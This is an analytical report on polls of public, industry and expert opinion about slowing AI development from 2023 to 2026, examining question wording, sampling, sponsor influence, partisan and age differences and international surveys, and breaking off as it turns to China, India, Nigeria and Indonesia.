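# Public demand for slower and more cautious AI, compared with what developers and experts want

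## Who wants what, and how polls measure it

Pollsters began regularly asking the public about artificial intelligence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They ask whether AI worries people, whether it is developing too quickly, and what governments should do about it. The research group AI Impacts lists 45 surveys of Americans in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which it updated until January 2024. In the 2023 polls that ask about speed, more people favor slowing AI development than speeding it up. The companies that build the most capable systems have mostly argued for continuing development, though both the industry and the public are divided.

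In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that favours caution. Of these voters, 72% preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Vox compared this with what industry leaders had been saying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the Atlantic that people in liberal democracies should cheer on his company's success rather than that of authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft had argued that slowing down would let China race ahead.

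Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also wrote in his newsletter, in a passage quoted by Vox, that the results seemed to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people more cautious and more drawn to a precautionary principle. (Vox calls Clark Anthropic's chief executive, but his own biography says he is co-founder and head of policy.) The phrase "elite opinion" makes the industry sound more united than it was. YouGov (2023) told respondents to another poll that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter, a few months before Clark wrote, asking for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems.

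By September 2026, some of the developers' leaders were asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed. Positions have therefore moved since the contrast of 2023.

### The groups and their demands

Any comparison between "the public" and "the industry" involves at least four groups. The first is the general public in each country. Pollsters can sample it, though some polls cover all adults and others, like the one for the AI Policy Institute, cover only voters. The second is the leaders of companies that develop AI. Their views come from interviews, essays and testimony, and they have commercial reasons to choose their words carefully. The third is those companies' staff, who may disagree with their employers. The fourth is AI researchers, who publish or present work on AI in universities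 or companies. Surveys reach them, but a survey of conference authors and a survey of university staff may draw on quite different people.

The demands also need to be separated, because headlines conflate several of them. A *pace judgement* is an opinion on whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed, and it names no policy. A *pace policy* is a measure meant to slow or stop development, such as a pause, a cap or a ban. *Safety standards* are binding requirements that allow development to continue, such as testing before release. General worry is separate from all three and may not lead to any demand.

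A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a legal pause, perhaps because they distrust the government that would enforce it. A company can likewise say it wants regulation while resisting any limit on speed. Vox noted that OpenAI had said it wanted regulation and had also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules.

The July 2023 poll shows how much the results depend on which demand the pollster asks about. The same 1,001 voters answered all the questions below within four days. The figures come from the AI Impacts catalogue, and the last column is 100 minus the total for the two sides.

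| What YouGov asked | Kind of demand | Cautious answer | Opposite answer | Rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go "slowly and deliberately", or speed up? (after brief arguments) | Speed, no measure named | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Slow down development and deployment, or do both more quickly? | Speed, no measure named | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Would it be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly? | Speed, no measure named | 62% | 26% | 12% |
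| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research? | Pace policy | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Must advanced models demonstrate safety before release? (after brief arguments) | Safety standards | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| A federal agency to regulate the use of AI? | Regulation in general | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Concerned or excited about AI? | General worry | 62% | 21% | 17% |

The famous figures of 72% against 8% do not appear together in any row. They seem to combine the cautious answer to one question with the opposite answer to another. The AI Policy Institute's home page later gave the result as 82% against 8%, which matches the first row. The release is also inconsistent about belief in a possible AI catastrophe, which it puts at 83% in its opening and 86% in its list of findings. Voters who wanted to slow down far outnumbered those who wanted to speed up on either version, but 72% against 12% is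 the better figure to cite.

Support falls from 72% for slowing down to 49% for a legally enforced pause, so a reader who knew only the headline would probably have greatly overestimated support for a pause. Requiring proof of safety has more support than a pause, at 65%, and less than half as much opposition. The brief arguments before the proof-of-safety question may explain part of the difference.

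Other polls combine speed and regulation in a single answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Some of those people may care mostly about slowness and others mostly about regulation, but the combined answer doesn't show how many are in each group.

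General worry is an even looser measure of demand for slower AI. In *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, without mentioning speed or law. Gallup's (2026) finding that Americans cooled towards AI in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes, is also about mood. Mood and policy preferences can move separately. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. Yet 57% of Republicans, by then the more confident party, wanted AI strictly regulated, as did 62% of Democrats.

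### Two opposite worries about public influence

What the public wants matters beyond ordinary democratic interest, partly because people who think about AI risk have two opposing worries about giving the public more say.

On one view, the public would be too lax about AI. Most people enjoy the products and have little reason to study how an advanced system might fail, so they might accept systems that specialists consider dangerous. On another view, the public would be too fearful, and would demand rules that cost a great deal and prevent little harm, or block useful applications because of remote or imaginary risks.

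A related concern is about governments more than voters. In June 2024 Clark warned that "Policy is a ratchet", meaning that power given to the state over AI would be very hard to take back (quoted in Willison, 2024). If so, adopting rules out of fear is riskier, although Clark was not writing about public fear.

A large majority for slowing down AI counts against the worry that the public is careless, but it is what we would expect if the public were panicky. So it matters whether such majorities are real and how firm they are.

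### What to check before trusting a number

Polls differ in how they find respondents. A *probability panel* recruits by random sampling, so nearly everyone in the population has some chance of being invited. Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel recruits this way, mostly by drawing home addresses at random, and Pew surveyed 5,023 of its members in June 2025. An *opt-in panel* consists of volunteers. The pollster picks a balanced group of them and then weights the answers, counting some people more than others, until the sample resembles the population. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the traits used in one such poll, including age, race, education and past vote. According to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), the AI Policy Institute weighted its poll by gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region.

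Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measures. People who volunteer for online surveys differ in other ways from people of the same age and education who don't. This is a real concern in polls about AI, since comfort with computers could affect the answers. It is hard to say which way this would bias the results. Probability panels have a milder version of the same problem because many of the people they invite decline.

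The margin of error covers only the error that comes from choosing respondents at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 American adults from a probability panel in June and July 2026. For a simple random sample of that size, and an answer that splits people evenly, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,320), or about 2.7 percentage points. Weighting makes the sample less precise, which the centre reports as a "design effect" of 1.67. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives about 3.5 points, in line with the published ±3.48. If the centre repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that distance of the true share, provided that random sampling was the only source of error.

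The loss of precision from weighting can be much larger. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, a different poll by the same group, had 1,053 respondents from web panels and a margin of error of ±4.9 points, the same as a random sample of about 400. The July 2023 poll had a margin of ±3.3 points. That is too small to matter for a gap like 72% against 12%, but true support for the enforced pause, measured at 49%, could be anywhere from just under 46% to just over 52%, so the poll cannot settle whether a majority of voters wanted one. With an opt-in panel, calculating the margin also requires assuming that weighted volunteers behave like a random sample.

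A large sample does not correct the bias from a leading question. On 3 April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, but the question opened by citing the technology leaders' letter and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Eight days later, a follow-up of 1,000 people with some of the questions modified found 58% for and 23% against. News may have changed a few minds in that time, but the wording is a likelier explanation for an 11-point fall in support.

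The form of the question also affects the results. *Agree-disagree items* ask people about a single statement, and some respondents will agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 92% agreed in 2023 that AI needs careful management. It is hard to imagine what disagreeing would mean, so we learn almost nothing from the item about which policies people would accept. The July 2023 poll is a more useful example because it asked about regulation in two ways. 82% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to self-regulate, but when the same voters had to choose between government regulation and industry self-regulation, 57% chose government and 18% industry. The first figure is more striking, but the questions are different,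 since a person can distrust both government and industry.

A *forced choice* makes people pick between stated alternatives, which avoids acquiescence, but whoever writes the question decides what the alternatives are. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between slowing down and going faster, with no option to continue at the current pace. When the polling firm Public First offered that option in March 2023, 39% chose it, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a result in between from the same year, when 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. In all of these polls, only a small minority wants faster development. Whether a majority wants slower development depends heavily on whether the question includes an option such as "about right".

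The order of the options can also bias the result, so Pew randomizes the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" and always puts "equally" last.

Polls can find more opposition when they don't offer "not sure" as an answer. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked Americans by phone about a federal agency for AI modelled on the regulator of drugs and medical devices, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. The July poll for the AI Policy Institute found 56% in favour of a federal agency, 14% opposed and 30% unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Phone interviewers usually record "don't know" only when someone volunteers it, whereas online polls tend to list it as an option. Some of those who opposed the agency in Monmouth's poll probably had no firm view, though the half-year gap and different wording prevent a direct comparison.

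Reports sometimes exclude respondents who are unsure and recalculate the percentages. YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that 50% supported government regulation of AI in the workplace, 21% opposed it and 29% were not sure. Without the unsure, support rises to 70%. The Annenberg centre keeps them in its totals, which is the stricter practice. When they are included, support for workplace regulation in the YouGov poll does not meet the definition of *majority caution*, which requires more than half of those surveyed to choose the slower, more regulated or more precautionary answer. Support for the enforced pause also falls just short.

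Polls naturally get many "not sure" answers when people have thought little about a subject. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) notes that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. It also notes that the median estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity was 1% in one survey and 15% in another, which suggests that respondents were reacting to the answer format more than reporting a belief. Eileen Yam of Pew, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, defends polling on AI on the ground that 95% of American adults now say they have heard or read at least a little about it. That is a low bar, and it justifies asking people how they feel about AI more than asking them to choose between licensing schemes.

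Lastly, a poll's sponsor can shape its result through the choice of questions, the arguments that come before them and the findings it puts first. The AI Policy Institute was open about its aims. In its launch release it promised to advocate caution, and complained that the field had no organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". It featured the 72% in that release and left the 49% who backed an enforced pause to the full results, which it linked. AI Impacts warns that, for several other groups with possible agendas, whether they publish a survey at all may depend on how it turns out. Sponsorship is a reason to check the wording, though the check does not always count against the sponsor. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause in June 2023, 56% supported it, seven points more than backed the enforced pause in the institute's poll a month later.

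## American polls on the speed and control of AI

By 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, even when pollsters offered "about right" as an answer. In late September the Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. Another 27% answered "about right", according to the AP's story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The AIMS survey found that 49% thought development was too fast in 2023, so the share has probably grown, though the two surveys used different samples.

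Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly and a third were content with the pace. YouGov (2026) found 71%, the highest of these figures, in an early May poll for the Economist, and 65% when it asked a similar question three weeks later.

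The six-point drop between the two YouGov polls is not good evidence that worry fell, because 12% of respondents in the second poll gave no view on the pace. The three answers add up to 100% in the first poll (71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow) but only 88% in the second (65%, 22% and 1%). Among people who gave a view, the too-fast share was 71% in the first poll and 74% (65/88) in the second. The same calculation raises Pew's 63% to 75%, because 16% of its respondents were not sure. It barely changes AP-NORC's 64%, because hardly any of its respondents were unsure.

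As in 2023, majorities for caution are larger when the pollster leaves out the middle answer. Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters to choose the top priority for American AI policy, and 80% picked careful development to address risks at home, while 19% picked rapid advancement to keep a lead over China and other nations. An Axios Harris poll from the same year split 77 to 23 the same way. These results don't mean that 80% of voters object to the current speed. Few people dislike the word "careful", and a voter who thinks the pace is fine can still prefer it to "rapid".

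Americans also want their country to compete. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most think the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet people generally prefer to slow down, and very few want AI stopped completely. Gallup has found that people want both American advancement and safety rules. A country can have both only if its lead is large enough or its rivals slow down too. When people have to rank the two aims, as in the Fox question, far more put caution first. Similarly, in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while about half say this of promoting innovation and slightly fewer say it of competing with China.

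About as many Americans are dissatisfied with the government's efforts to regulate AI as with the pace of AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% say it has done "too little". Neither question was about a specific rule that would affect respondents.

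Two groups that campaign for caution have polled Americans about particular measures. One result is from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and the other is from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In the table, text in quotation marks is the pollster's wording, and the other questions are paraphrased.

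| Kind of demand | Pollster and sponsor | Date | Sample and panel | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace judgement | AP-NORC (own poll) | 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability | Is AI in the US developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% / 27% / 8% |
| Pace judgement | Pew Research Center (own poll) | 17–23 Feb 2026 | US adults, probability | Is AI advancing "too quickly", "at about the right pace" or "too slowly"? | 63% / 19% / 2%; 16% not sure |
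| Pace judgement | YouGov for the Economist | 9–11 May 2026 | US adults, opt-in | Is AI development moving too fast, about right or too slowly? | 71% / 27% / 2% |
| Careful or fast | Fox News (own poll) | 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, random draw from voter file | "Careful development to address potential risks" or "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead"? | 80% / 19% |
| Slow but do not stop | YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults, opt-in | What should happen to AI development? | Preference for slowing down; "very few" for a complete stop |
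| Regulation in general | Annenberg Public Policy Center (own poll) | 17 Feb–20 Mar 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens, probability | How much has government done to regulate AI? | 65% "too little" |
| Pace policy | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults, text message and online panel | Support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% support |
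| Pace policy | AI Policy Institute (own poll) | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% / 17% |
| Pace policy or safety standards | AI Policy Institute (own poll) | 10–11 June 2026 | Same voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards? | 21% / 66% |
| Safety standards | AI Policy Institute (own poll) | 10–11 June 2026 | Same voters | Mandatory standards, or no regulation? | 78% / 8% |

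### How the alternative changes the answer

In the table, support for the pause is 64%, while support for the temporary ban is 63% in one row and 21% in the next. The difference is mostly due to what other options people could choose.

The Future of Life Institute reported two different results of 64%. The first is the share who support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The second is the share who say that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), give 30% for "never", which leaves 34% for waiting. The survey defined superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only the first result measures support for a general pause, because someone could want to hold back superhuman AI but be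 happy for companies to keep developing less capable systems.

Respondents rated the pause and other approaches separately, on a scale from strong support to strong opposition, so they could support more than one. Since 64% supported the pause and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, at least 37% must have supported both. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% backed unrestricted development, so some must have supported both, even though they are opposites. Ratings like these show which policies people find acceptable, but not which one they would pick.

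The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters to choose between three policies, two at a time. Under "no regulation", users of AI would be responsible for illegal activity. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe. Voters preferred standards to the ban, and the ban to no regulation.

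Support for the ban fell by 42 points between its two pairings, although its terms stayed the same. At least 42% of the voters polled therefore chose the ban in one question but not in the other. Their views could still be consistent, because someone who wants protection from dangerous AI will choose a ban if it is the only protection offered, and may prefer a milder measure when there is one. Standards won 78% in one pairing and 66% in the other, so at least 44% of voters chose them both times (78 + 66 − 100 = 44). At most 21% can have chosen the ban both times.

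This helps explain the 64% support for a pause. The question offered no rival policy, so people probably compared the pause with the current situation as they saw it, and most Americans think the government is doing too little. Voters choosing between a ban and no regulation faced a similar choice, and 63% of them chose the ban. The two figures are so close partly by luck, since the samples and definitions differed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but only 21% preferred a ban to standards, so the poll's agree-disagree items are no better a guide to what people would choose.

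Still, the wording of the comparison favors standards. The AI Policy Institute's report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the three pairings, as worded in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), contain no counterargument. They do not mention cost, delay or competition with China, and they describe standards as preventing bioweapons and loss of control. The institute did include the opponents' case in another question, about a formal safety review before release, which 65% supported and 19% opposed. The majority for standards therefore seems real, but 78% is a generous estimate of its size. A voter who doubted that guardrails could stop an AI from evading control might also go back to preferring the ban.

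The institute ran a similar test on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban and 21% chose to allow it. When the data centre came with guardrails, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% would allow the centre. The guardrails covered safety, transparency and job protections such as retraining, so it isn't clear which part changed people's minds. In the later of its two polls, YouGov asked simply about building data centres in people's communities, which 60% opposed and 24% favoured. That is close to the result for a centre without rules, which suggests that many people assume there will be few rules unless told otherwise.

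The AI Policy Institute overstates this result when it says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. If only 47% of all voters chose that option over a ban, those figures can hardly come from the same question. They fit the third pairing, in which voters preferred a regulated centre to an unregulated one by 73% to 6% and could not reject both.

### Party and age

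Majorities in both parties favor caution, but the gap between them varies by poll. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap was much smaller in YouGov's early May poll, at 77% to 68%, and smaller again in its second, at 71% to 66%. Republican support for caution may have fallen over the summer, since by September President Trump had come out against slowing AI down. The change of pollster could also account for much of the difference. Finding out would require asking the same panel the same question again.

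Democrats and Republicans mostly agree about AI standards and disagree more about a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation. When the only choices were a ban or no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. That 17-point gap contradicts the institute's report, which calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest in the study as 11 points, on export controls. The topline results contradict the report on other questions too. For example, the gap was 12 points when 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight, after an introduction that compared the review to the one for new drugs.

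Neither party has gained an advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% think neither can do a good job. Similar shares of both parties' supporters want the government to prioritize human control and protecting workers. They differ more over environmental harm, which matters more to Democrats, and over competition with other countries, which matters more to Republicans.

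The evidence on age conflicts. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or over, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose steadily with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. YouGov asked about speed and also found older people more worried, with 79% of those 65 and over saying AI was moving too fast, against 64% of those under 30. The conflict therefore does not seem to come only from the AI Policy Institute's question, although people can be excited about AI and still think it is moving too fast.

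The type of sample looks like a better explanation. Fox News drew its respondents at random from a list of voters, and those under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour careful development, as Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Young people were therefore more cautious than old people in two random samples, but less cautious in two opt-in samples. In the Bryson Gillette survey, which combined text messages with an online panel, the people who wanted to hold back superhuman AI skewed older, as in the opt-in polls. Young people who volunteer for web surveys may well be keener on technology than other young people.

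Careless answering could produce the same pattern. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks but kept them in the sample. Random clicking would move a group's results towards the middle on every question, and the youngest voters it surveyed are closer to the middle on several. Among these voters, 74% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, compared with 86% of all voters, and 50% prefer required government review to voluntary review, compared with 65%. The same results would also appear if young people really did hold milder views.

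The random samples deserve more weight, but there are only two of them, and the Fox question mentioned China, which may matter more to older voters. Which age group is more worried also depends on the issue. In the YouGov poll, young adults were less troubled by the pace of AI, though most still thought it was moving too fast. But they were more likely than older people to fear for jobs that they or their families rely on, and 60% were somewhat or very worried. Young Americans also seem to be growing more negative about AI in other ways. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% between 2025 and 2026, with an especially large drop among adults under 30.

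### Whether the sponsor matters

The best way to check for a sponsor's influence is to compare the campaigners' poll results with independent pollsters' results on similar questions. On most of these questions, the campaigners' figures are no higher.

The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from its probability panel in the same month and found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The institute found slightly more concern but twice as much excitement, so the gap between the two was smaller. Its poll let people answer that they were "somewhat" excited or concerned, which may have drawn in some who would have told Pew that they felt both equally.

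In a 2024 poll by the institute, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing ahead with the most powerful systems, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. A year and a half later, Fox News found 80% support for its careful option.

The institute found that 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Fox News found almost the same level of support for government when it asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. State governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%) together received 61%, while the technology industry received 28% and 11% wanted no regulation. The industry was the most common single answer only because the government vote was split three ways.

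Independent polls also find that large majorities support specific rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, compared with the 71% that the AI Policy Institute found for mandatory safety testing before release. In mid-2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults on five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals.

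The Future of Life Institute's finding of 64% support for a pause is harder to check, because the survey first described "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI and the controversy over building them. The finding is consistent with YouGov's 2023 polls, though the majorities in those polls supported a smaller request, a six-month pause.

Sponsorship seems to have more effect on which questions are asked and how the results are summarized. The AI Policy Institute says that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority over AI. It adds the 20% who would let states set their own rules to the 50% who would let them do so only until Congress passes a law. It could equally have added that 50% to the 16% who would bar state rules now, and reported that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once there is a federal law.

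The Future of Life Institute's survey gave respondents a list of risks to rate as reasons not to develop advanced AI. For superhuman AI, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to build it, and the other five risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%. The institute writes that respondents "cite" replacement and extinction as top reasons, but the survey supplied the reasons and all six scored about the same. People can also consider extinction a good reason not to build something without expecting it to happen. When YouGov asked whether people agreed that "if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die", a statement adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

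## Surveys across countries

In six rich Western countries, more people want to pause AI development than want to continue it, though they are rarely a majority. There is less evidence from other countries. Most large international surveys ask how people feel about AI or whom they trust to regulate it, but don't mention the speed of development.

The most direct test is a poll that Public First, a British research firm, ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing development because it would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, according to *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο*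 (2026), the Greek newspaper To Pontiki's version of Politico's article. IRTAFAX's Ukrainian-language *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives more precise figures of 45.1% to 50.8% for pausing and 30.6% to 39.8% for continuing.

In all six countries, more people support a pause than support continuing, by a margin larger than chance would explain. Even if the lowest figure for pausing and the highest for continuing came from the same country, the gap would be 5.3 points, and the sampling error on such a gap is about 4 points with 2,000 respondents. It is less clear whether a majority supports a pause in any country. With the published margin of ±2.2 points, true support could be anywhere from 48.6% to 53% in the UK, and it is below half in Germany. Depending on the country, 9% to 24% of people picked neither side. Among those who picked a side, at least 53% chose the pause in every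 country.

Some coverage overstated this result. To Pontiki uses the Greek term for a relative majority, meaning the largest group but not necessarily more than half. A Romanian version of the same article, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, reports that "a majority" of adults in the US, Canada and Europe want a pause.

To choose a pause, respondents also had to agree that AI is already good enough, which may have put off some who think today's AI is bad. But they could not choose slower development or development under strict rules. American polls found less support for slowing down or for a ban when respondents could choose the current pace or mandatory standards instead. Support for a pause in Europe and Canada would probably also fall if respondents could choose standards.

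In an earlier British poll, Center for Data Innovation (2024) reports, majorities of UK adults supported labelling AI-generated content, making AI companies legally liable, and requiring them to disclose details of their models and training. A ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea than a good one. A ban on research sounds broader and more permanent than a pause, so the same public could oppose a ban and support a pause. British opinion may also have become more cautious about AI in the two years between the polls.

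Recent news could have raised the 2026 figures. Public First began interviewing the day after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Respondents in all six countries also tended to think that AI lab staff who warn that AI could kill everyone are sincere rather than marketing their products. It would be worth repeating the question in a month with less AI news.

### Falling behind, and the risk of extinction

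Public First also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind others in AI if it meant a safer approach. In Canada and the UK, 53% said they would. In several countries, more people accepted falling behind than rejected it. Trump voters were more reluctant, and nearly half said the US should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

This question is a stricter test of caution than asking whether AI should be safe, because it includes a downside. That downside varies by country. American companies build many of the leading models, so the US could lose its lead. The European Union has almost no developers of the most advanced models (France's Mistral is the main candidate), so falling behind would leave most Europeans roughly where they are. British and Canadian respondents also give up less than Americans do by choosing safety.

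More people said that AI is dangerous than said that it should be paused. According to IRTAFAX, between 55% and 65% of people in each country thought there was at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity. No more than 51% in any country chose a pause, so some people in every country must see such a risk and still not want a pause. "Moderate" is vague, and may mean a 2% chance to one person and 40% to another. On average, 25.8% chose "moderate", so the share who saw a larger risk is somewhere between 29% and 39%. That share includes the 12% who, on average, said humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. Between 22% and 33%, depending on the country, thought the risk was very low or absent.

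### Hope and caution together

A week after the Politico poll, Gallup published a survey that seems to conflict with it. Working with Microsoft, Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). On average, 72% said they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, New York Times). Negative feelings were more common than positive ones only in Egypt, the Palestinian territories and the United States (Crónica, *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA*, 2026).

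Both surveys covered the UK and Canada. Gallup found that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in all but three of its 37 countries, and neither the UK nor Canada was an exception. In the other survey, more people in these two countries wanted to pause AI than continue, and 53% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. Unless one of the surveys is badly wrong, many Britons and Canadians must feel good about AI in some way and still want it developed more slowly.

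Gallup's categories make this combination more likely. It counts curiosity as a positive feeling, but people are often curious about things they distrust. Respondents could also report several feelings, and since 72% and 41% add up to 113%, at least 13% on average must have reported both positive and negative ones. Ipsos, which polls 32 countries each year, found in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) that AI makes almost equal shares of people excited and nervous, and that often the same people feel both.

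Optimism about AI looks much weaker when people have to weigh it against their concern. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries Pew's usual question of whether they felt more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Futurism reports that "more excited" was not the most common answer in any country, and that no more than 30% chose it anywhere. According to New Space Economy, the share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. South Korea's low figure does not mean much enthusiasm, because 61% there felt equally concerned and excited. That was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries. Reading only one of the two surveys would be misleading, because Gallup's results suggest that most of the world welcomes AI and Pew's suggest that hardly anyone does.

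People may also expect AI to help them personally while harming others. For example, someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still worry that it will replace a colleague. Pablo Diego-Rosell, who wrote up Gallup's results in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), told the New York Times that people in the worried Western countries tend to think AI could be good for the individual but less so for the country. Worry about jobs is one reason. Pew also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, though not the same ones as Gallup, and found pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026).

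None of these feelings determines what a person wants governments to do. Two people may both expect great benefits from AI and want regulation so that the benefits arrive safely. One may think that testing can keep up with the current pace, while the other may think that it needs more time and favour a pause.

Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a survey of nine European countries in which people use AI, see its benefits, and want rules but not bans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% of respondents gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Far fewer Germans and French people declined to pick a side in Politico's forced-choice question, so some of those who picked one probably had no strong opinion.

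People can also become more positive about AI while demand for caution stays strong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI data whose chapter on public opinion draws on Ipsos, reports that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany between 2022 and 2025, by 10 in France and by 5 in Great Britain. In September 2026, more people in all three countries wanted a pause than wanted to continue. Opinion may now be changing less than these figures suggest, because the 2022 Ipsos survey was the last before ChatGPT affected public opinion. Ipsos says that attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since.

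### China, India, Nigeria and Indonesia

These four countries have about two-fifths of the world's people, so whether public demand for caution is international depends a good deal on them. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI* focuses on North America and Europe and warns against generalising its findings to other regions.

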